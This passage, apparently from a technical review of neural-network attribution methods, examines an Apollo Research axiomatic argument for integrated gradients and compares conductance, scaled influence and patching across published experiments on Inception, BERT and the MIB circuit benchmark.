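*Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a theoretical argument for blending the activations. The argument concerns how strongly a feature in one layer depends on each feature in the layer before. It starts from four of the axioms for integrated gradients (implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy) and adds a fifth, consistency under coordinate transformations.

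The fifth axiom relies on the fact that we can describe a layer's activation vector using any set of axes. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the activation vector, all the other coordinates are 0. The axiom requires the first coordinate to receive the whole attribution and the others none because, according to Apollo Research, coordinates that are not active cannot influence anything. Apollo Research concludes that only the straight line from the baseline to the activation vector satisfies all five axioms.

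#### What the fifth axiom excludes

Taken literally, the fifth axiom excludes very little. In the rotated coordinates, the activation vector is (r, 0, …, 0). A monotone path from the origin to that point cannot move along any other axis, because it would have to reverse direction to return to 0. So when a monotone path method is reapplied in the new coordinates, the first coordinate always receives the entire attribution. The Shapley value therefore satisfies the axiom, as integrated gradients does.

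The argument also needs the premise that the path is a fixed curve in activation space, which stays the same when the axes change. With that premise, the argument works for any single path. If the path leaves the straight line, it moves for a while along some direction perpendicular to the activation vector. A function that responds to that direction only on that stretch then gives the direction a nonzero score, which the axiom forbids.

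Conductance uses a fixed curve of this kind, and it does violate the axiom. Rotate the example's axes so that one coordinate follows the sum s = h1 + h2 and the other the difference d = h1 − h2. (Their lengths do not affect the scores.) The activation vector (1, 1) lies along s, and d is 0 at both ends. Now let the output be s·d instead of h1·h2:

| Path through the layer | Score of s | Score of d |
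|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 |
| Path taken by conductance | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Along the straight line, d receives no attribution because it stays at 0. But as the inputs rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1), d falls to −1/2 and then returns to 0, and the output changes along with it. Saying that d cannot have influenced anything assumes that only the two endpoints count. That assumption is reasonable if one is only comparing two activation vectors, but using it against conductance begs the question, because conductance is meant to follow what happens between the endpoints.

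The post's proof also relies on Friedman's theorem for the claim that the first four axioms allow only averages of monotone paths, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that these axioms also allow paths that double back. The fifth axiom partly fixes this because it rules out any single path that leaves the straight line, and a path that overshoots along the line and returns gives the same scores as the straight path. But the first four axioms also allow methods that are not averages of paths of limited length, such as the one based on the mixed second derivative, so the proof should be explicitly limited to path methods.

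#### Whether all axes are equal

Another premise is that hidden layers have no obvious preferred axes. This is plausible for the running total to which a transformer's layers add their outputs, but much less so for the neurons inside a feed-forward block, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that these neurons have preferred axes, unlike the block's outputs, and reports that circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

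In the example, h1 is a gate because the ReLU acts on that coordinate alone. Nothing in the network acts separately on s or d.

Even if a path does not depend on the choice of axes, the scores it gives single neurons or features do. For the original output h1·h2, the straight line gives h1 and h2 a score of 1/2 each, but in the coordinates s and d it gives s the whole output and d none. But a whole block's score, the sum of gradient times change over all its coordinates, is the same for any choice of axes, whichever of the paths one uses.

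Straight lines also stay straight only under linear changes of coordinates. If the network stored r = √h1 and squared it inside g, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give r a score of 2/3 and h2 a score of 1/3, while the conductances would remain 3/4 and 1/4. So rotating the axes doesn't change the path used when blending the activations, and rescaling a unit nonlinearly doesn't change the conductance scores. Choosing between the two methods requires deciding which kind of change should not matter.

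#### The baseline and the dataset

The five axioms do not specify a baseline, and Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose one. Zero is arbitrary if the layer includes constants. Using the average activation over a dataset can give two layers baselines that do not correspond, which makes their attributions inconsistent. In the example, if the inputs are spread evenly over the diagonal, the average input is (1/2, 1/2), where h1 is 0, but the average of h1 over those inputs is 1/4.

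Comparing two actual runs of the model avoids this mismatch, because each layer's baseline is whatever the baseline input produces there. Conductance has this advantage, as does Marks and colleagues' method for paired prompts.

The fifth axiom also implies that, for a single input, the direction that mattered is always the direction of the activation vector itself, as one participant in the project concedes in the discussion below the post. Every input would then have its own "feature", which explains nothing about how the network works in general.

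Apollo Research therefore combines a unit's scores across many inputs by taking their root mean square, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. A unit that scores 1 on one input and −1 on another has an average of 0 but a root mean square of 1. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness, one of the axioms the argument began with.

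## How closely the scores agree in experiments

Researchers have rarely calculated two scores for the same units and compared the numbers, which would show directly whether the scores agree. In most experiments, they instead switch units off, measure how much the output changes, and check which score best predicted the change. Two scores can predict these changes equally well and still disagree about individual units.

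### Removing one filter at a time

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on the Inception classifier, using 100 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. They correlated these drops with the conductances, then repeated the process for internal influence, the activation itself, and gradient × activation. (Their printed formula for gradient × activation doesn't specify where to take the gradient, but their examples use the input.) They ran a similar test on the review classifier, with 100 sentences.

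| Score | Correlation with removal, Inception | Correlation with removal, review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Removing filters in order of conductance changed Inception's answer after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for just 5 pictures.

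Gradient × activation agrees more closely with removal than conductance does, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn against concluding that it is the best score. Setting a single activation to 0 lowers the output by roughly the activation times the gradient, so the test favours the score that equals this product. They use the test only to separate conductance and gradient × activation from the other two scores.

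Internal influence was at a disadvantage for two reasons that have little to do with paths. It depends on the scale of each unit, and the Inception filters came from nine different layers. It also counts sensitivity to inactive units, whose removal changes nothing. Scaled influence would largely avoid both problems, but Dhamdhere and colleagues did not test it. Their correlations therefore can't show how much of conductance's advantage comes from multiplying by the activation change and how much comes from tracking when the activation changes.

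The negative correlation in the review classifier needs a better explanation than the one Dhamdhere and colleagues give. They point out that the inputs, which are word embeddings, are mostly negative, so leaving them out of internal influence can reverse signs. But influence also leaves out the unit's response to each input, which can also be negative. Conductance includes both factors, and multiplying each input's change by the unit's response to it and adding up the products gives the change in the unit's activation. A ReLU unit that starts at 0 cannot end below 0, so for such a unit, leaving out both factors never reverses the sign.

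The correlation can be negative just because the filters' activations change by different amounts. Suppose two filters have influences of −1 and −2, and their activations rise by 10 and 1. The products are −10 and −2, which rank the filters in the opposite order.

#### Choosing features for a classifier

In another experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues took four sets of five ImageNet labels, with about 50 pictures per label. They averaged each score over 30 training pictures per label, kept the highest-scoring filters, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on the remaining pictures over all four sets. Guessing would give 20%.

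| Filters chosen by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |

This is better evidence for conductance than the removal test, because nothing in the procedure obviously favours it. Conductance did not lead in every case, though. With 15 filters and five kinds of water vessel, internal influence led by 71.95% to 70.73%, a difference of one picture.

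With 20 filters, gradient × activation closes about three quarters of the gap between influence and conductance, even though it uses no path. With five filters, it closes only about two fifths. Weighting by activation therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of conductance's advantage. Scaled influence would again have been the natural score to add to the comparison.

### Resetting many units at once

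Switching a filter off sets its activation to 0, but conductance measures changes from the baseline, where the activation may not be 0. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this mismatch by resetting units to their baseline values. They used their handwritten-digit network, with a black image as the baseline. In each of two convolutional layers, they picked the 10% of units whose activations had changed most and reset them together. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores.

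The output here was the winning digit's score minus the average over all the digits. The table gives the average size of the error.

| Score | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Activation change × gradient at the input | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

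Conductance and the single gradient have almost the same error, and taking ten times as many steps hardly changes conductance. This is probably because the network's constants are small compared with its activations. The network would then be close to the ReLU network without constants described earlier, where these scores coincide. If so, scaled influence would also have had about the same error.

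Shrikumar and colleagues caution against expecting the same match elsewhere, because a single gradient fails when the output has saturated. The test also sums over a tenth of the layer's units before making any comparison, so it can't show that the scores agree for individual units.

The number of units one resets helps to determine which score looks best. In the example network, the two units can be reset separately or together:

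| Units reset | Drop in output | Conductance | Activation change × gradient | Scaled influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| h2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |

The single gradient looks perfect under separate resets, while conductance, like any score that satisfies completeness, looks perfect when the whole layer is reset. No set of scores could predict all three drops by addition, because the two separate drops are 1 each and the drop for the whole layer is also 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues' test corresponds to the first two rows, and Shrikumar and colleagues' test lies between those rows and the last.

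### Routes through BERT

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* compares conductance with internal influence in a language model, alongside a measure of its own. A pattern is a sequence of nodes that starts at an input and ends at the output, such as x1, h1, f. Its influence is the average, over the distribution of interest, of the product of the derivatives from each node to the next. For a pattern with one internal unit, this is the average of

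(∂g/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i).

Multiplying the influence of a pattern with one internal node by the input's change, Δx_i, gives C_ij, the entry for input i and unit j in the conductance table. The paper describes this influence as reducing to conductance, although its definition of pattern influence omits Δx_i. In the example network, both inputs change by 1, so the pattern from x1 through h1 has an influence of 3/8, equal to the conductance for x1 and h1. Longer patterns follow narrower routes, through one chosen node in each layer.

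The search is greedy because a model has too many routes to test each one. It starts with only the input and output, then goes through the layers in order, adding the node from each layer that gives the pattern the most influence. The nodes are whole embeddings, one for each word position in each layer. For comparison, the researchers also picked one node per layer by conductance and by internal influence.

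They then kept only the chosen nodes, set all the others to zero, and measured the model's accuracy, which would be about 0.5 if it guessed. A six-layer BERT chose between "is" and "are", or between reflexive words such as "himself" and "themselves", in 1,000 sentences for each type of construction. A twelve-layer BERT classified 220 short reviews as positive or not.

| Task | Full model | Pattern influence | Conductance | Internal influence | Random nodes |
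|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after an object relative clause | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Verb, after a subject relative clause | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verb, inside a sentence complement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Verb, across a prepositional phrase | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reflexive, number | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Reflexive, gender | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
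| Sentiment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Conductance beats influence on every task, usually by a wide margin, and influence is often no better than picking nodes at random. But the comparison was uneven. Conductance has a separate entry for each input word, so it can give a different route for each one, whereas influence does not refer to the inputs and so ranks a layer's nodes the same way for every word. Each node is also a list of numbers with a list of derivatives, and the paper's definition of influence doesn't specify how to combine those derivatives into one score. Conductance and scaled influence both have a natural total, because they weight each derivative by how far its coordinate moves, but scaled influence was not in the comparison.

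A reduced model can be highly accurate without working like the original. On the gender task, keeping only the nodes chosen by conductance raised accuracy from 0.73 to 0.95, so the reduced model must have answered at least 22% of the sentences differently. Such improvements are likely because the search selects nodes that increase the quantity of interest, which is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

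Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much of the influence a pattern carries. On the grammar tasks, the chosen patterns carried 22% to 33% of the positive influence. On the sentiment task they carried only 7%, yet the reduced model was right 97% of the time.

A finer search of BERT also chose between attention heads and skip connections, which copy an embedding from one layer to the next. Skip connections made up about three quarters of the nodes in the patterns it found. When the researchers replaced each skip connection with all the attention heads in its layer, accuracy dropped to between 0.48 and 0.58, even though the model kept many more nodes.

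### Conductance and scaled influence on MIB

MIB, the circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, directly compares conductance with scaled influence. Its tasks include completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", adding and subtracting numbers, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has a partner, usually with a different correct answer. A method ranks the model's components, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with those from the partner prompt.

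The benchmark then measures how strongly the model's output still favors the original answer. This number, called faithfulness, is 0 if the model behaves as it does with every component replaced, and 1 if its output favors the original answer as strongly as the full model's does. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the components and then climbs to 1.

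Arora and colleagues ran both formulas on whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with five points on the line from one prompt to the other. They also ran scaled influence with ten points. These are the CPR values on the validation set:

| Task and model | Scaled influence, 5 points | Conductance, 5 points | Scaled influence, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion, GPT-2 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
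| Sentence completion, Qwen 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| Sentence completion, Gemma 2 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| Sentence completion, Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| Addition, Llama 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Subtraction, Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
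| Easy science questions, Gemma 2 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.30 |

This is why Arora and colleagues say the two formulas "strongly agree". The averages differ by only 0.01, and the gap is at most 0.08 on nine of the twelve rows. But on two of those nine, both methods did no better than a random ranking, so the small gap there shows only that both failed. The other three rows, all for Llama, have gaps of 0.13 to 0.23, and the averages are close partly because these gaps have opposite signs.

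The results also depend on the number of points. Going from five to ten raised the average for scaled influence by 0.48, far more than the 0.01 difference between the two formulas. At five points, error in the integral may therefore hide the effect of the covariance term. Comparing the formulas at ten points would be a fairer test, but the table has no ten-point result for conductance.

Choosing the points at random can also help. Expected gradients, which does this, scored 1.31 with a fifth as many gradients as the five-point version. A fixed set of points repeats the same integration error on every pair, whereas the errors from random points tend to cancel over many pairs. For connections between components, the number of points mattered much less, and doubling it raised the average only from 1.56 to 1.61.

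#### What the agreement implies about the covariance

The covariance, which is the difference between the two scores, could still be large for many components, because the benchmark uses only their order.

In the example network, scaled influence gives (1/2, 1/4) and conductance gives (3/4, 1/4). Both put h1 first, so they would agree perfectly on any test based on rankings, even though the covariance makes up a third of h1's conductance. Similar CPR or compactness values are even weaker evidence that the scores agree, because two different rankings can perform equally well. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness to give small circuits more weight. It measures how often the model still scores the original answer higher, and both formulas average 0.29.

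Measuring the covariance requires comparing the two scores unit by unit, with enough points for both to converge. This would take almost no extra computation, since both formulas use the same gradients and activations.

### One gradient or an average of several

Whether a method uses a single gradient or an average along the line matters much more than whether it uses scaled influence or conductance. On MIB's heads and blocks, attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, had an average CPR of 0.46, compared with 1.30 for scaled influence with ten points.

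How badly it does depends on the task and on the size of the units, even within one model. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on four kinds of subject-verb agreement and on four kinds of arithmetic, including sums with months and hours. Averaging their CPR values over each group of four tasks gives:

| Units and tasks | Attribution patching | Scaled influence | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
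| Heads and blocks, verb agreement | 1.18 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| Heads and blocks, arithmetic | 0.14 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Feed-forward neurons, verb agreement | 1.77 | 1.81 | 0.25 |
| Feed-forward neurons, arithmetic | 1.21 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

On verb agreement, attribution patching, which uses one gradient, does as well as averaging gradients. On arithmetic, measured by CPR, it ranks heads and blocks slightly worse than chance but ranks neurons slightly better than scaled influence does. CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, though, and by compactness attribution patching does worse on the neurons too, scoring 0.34 against 0.52 for scaled influence. Testing the method only on verb agreement would not have revealed its failure on arithmetic.

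Changing how the gradient flows backwards can work as well as averaging gradients. AttnLRP and GIM, which both alter the gradient through the attention layers, scored 1.32 and 1.31 on MIB with a single backward pass. GIM's designers attribute many failures of gradient methods to saturation in those layers. RelP, which holds the attention weights constant, scored only 0.72.

Arora and colleagues also correlated some of the rankings with each other. The gradient methods that did poorly on MIB ranked attention heads much as the learned ranking did, but ranked feed-forward blocks differently. Two methods can therefore agree overall but rank one type of component differently.

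### Patching as a standard

Scaled influence scores higher on MIB than activation patching, even though many of these formulas are meant to approximate patching. Copying components one at a time from the partner prompt into the original run, and ranking them by the effect, gives an average CPR of 1.15. Scaled influence with ten points gives 1.30 with far less computation. A higher CPR on this benchmark therefore does not necessarily mean a closer match to patching.

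Patching also gives different rankings depending on which run it starts from, even when the components and prompt pairs are the same. Instead of starting from the original run, one can start from the partner prompt's run and copy in single components from the original. Ranking components by how far this restores the original answer gives an average CPR of 0.28, barely above chance.

The example network shows how this can happen. Resetting either unit removes the whole output, but restoring either one alone recovers none of it, so restoring units one at a time misses units that only work together. If the output were max(h1, h2), restoring either unit would recover the full output, but resetting one would have no effect because the other would still supply the full value. Resetting units one at a time therefore misses backups. The MIB results suggest that few components in these models can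 restore an answer alone.

Agreement with an intervention therefore can't show which score is correct. Patching and conductance correspond to different paths, so a difference between them may only mean that they measure different things. An intervention can still show that a score works poorly for a particular task, such as finding a small set of components that preserves an answer.

Even then, the result depends on the measure. Removing components that oppose an answer strengthens the model's preference for it, which can push faithfulness above 1 and raise CPR. Mueller and colleagues therefore also define the circuit-model distance, the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, for people who want to explain everything the model does, including the parts that work against the answer. The best possible distance is 0, and a random ranking gets about 0.75. Arora and colleagues' learned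 ranking has an average CPR of 2.06, far ahead of every formula here, but this means its distance must be at least 1.06, which is worse than random.
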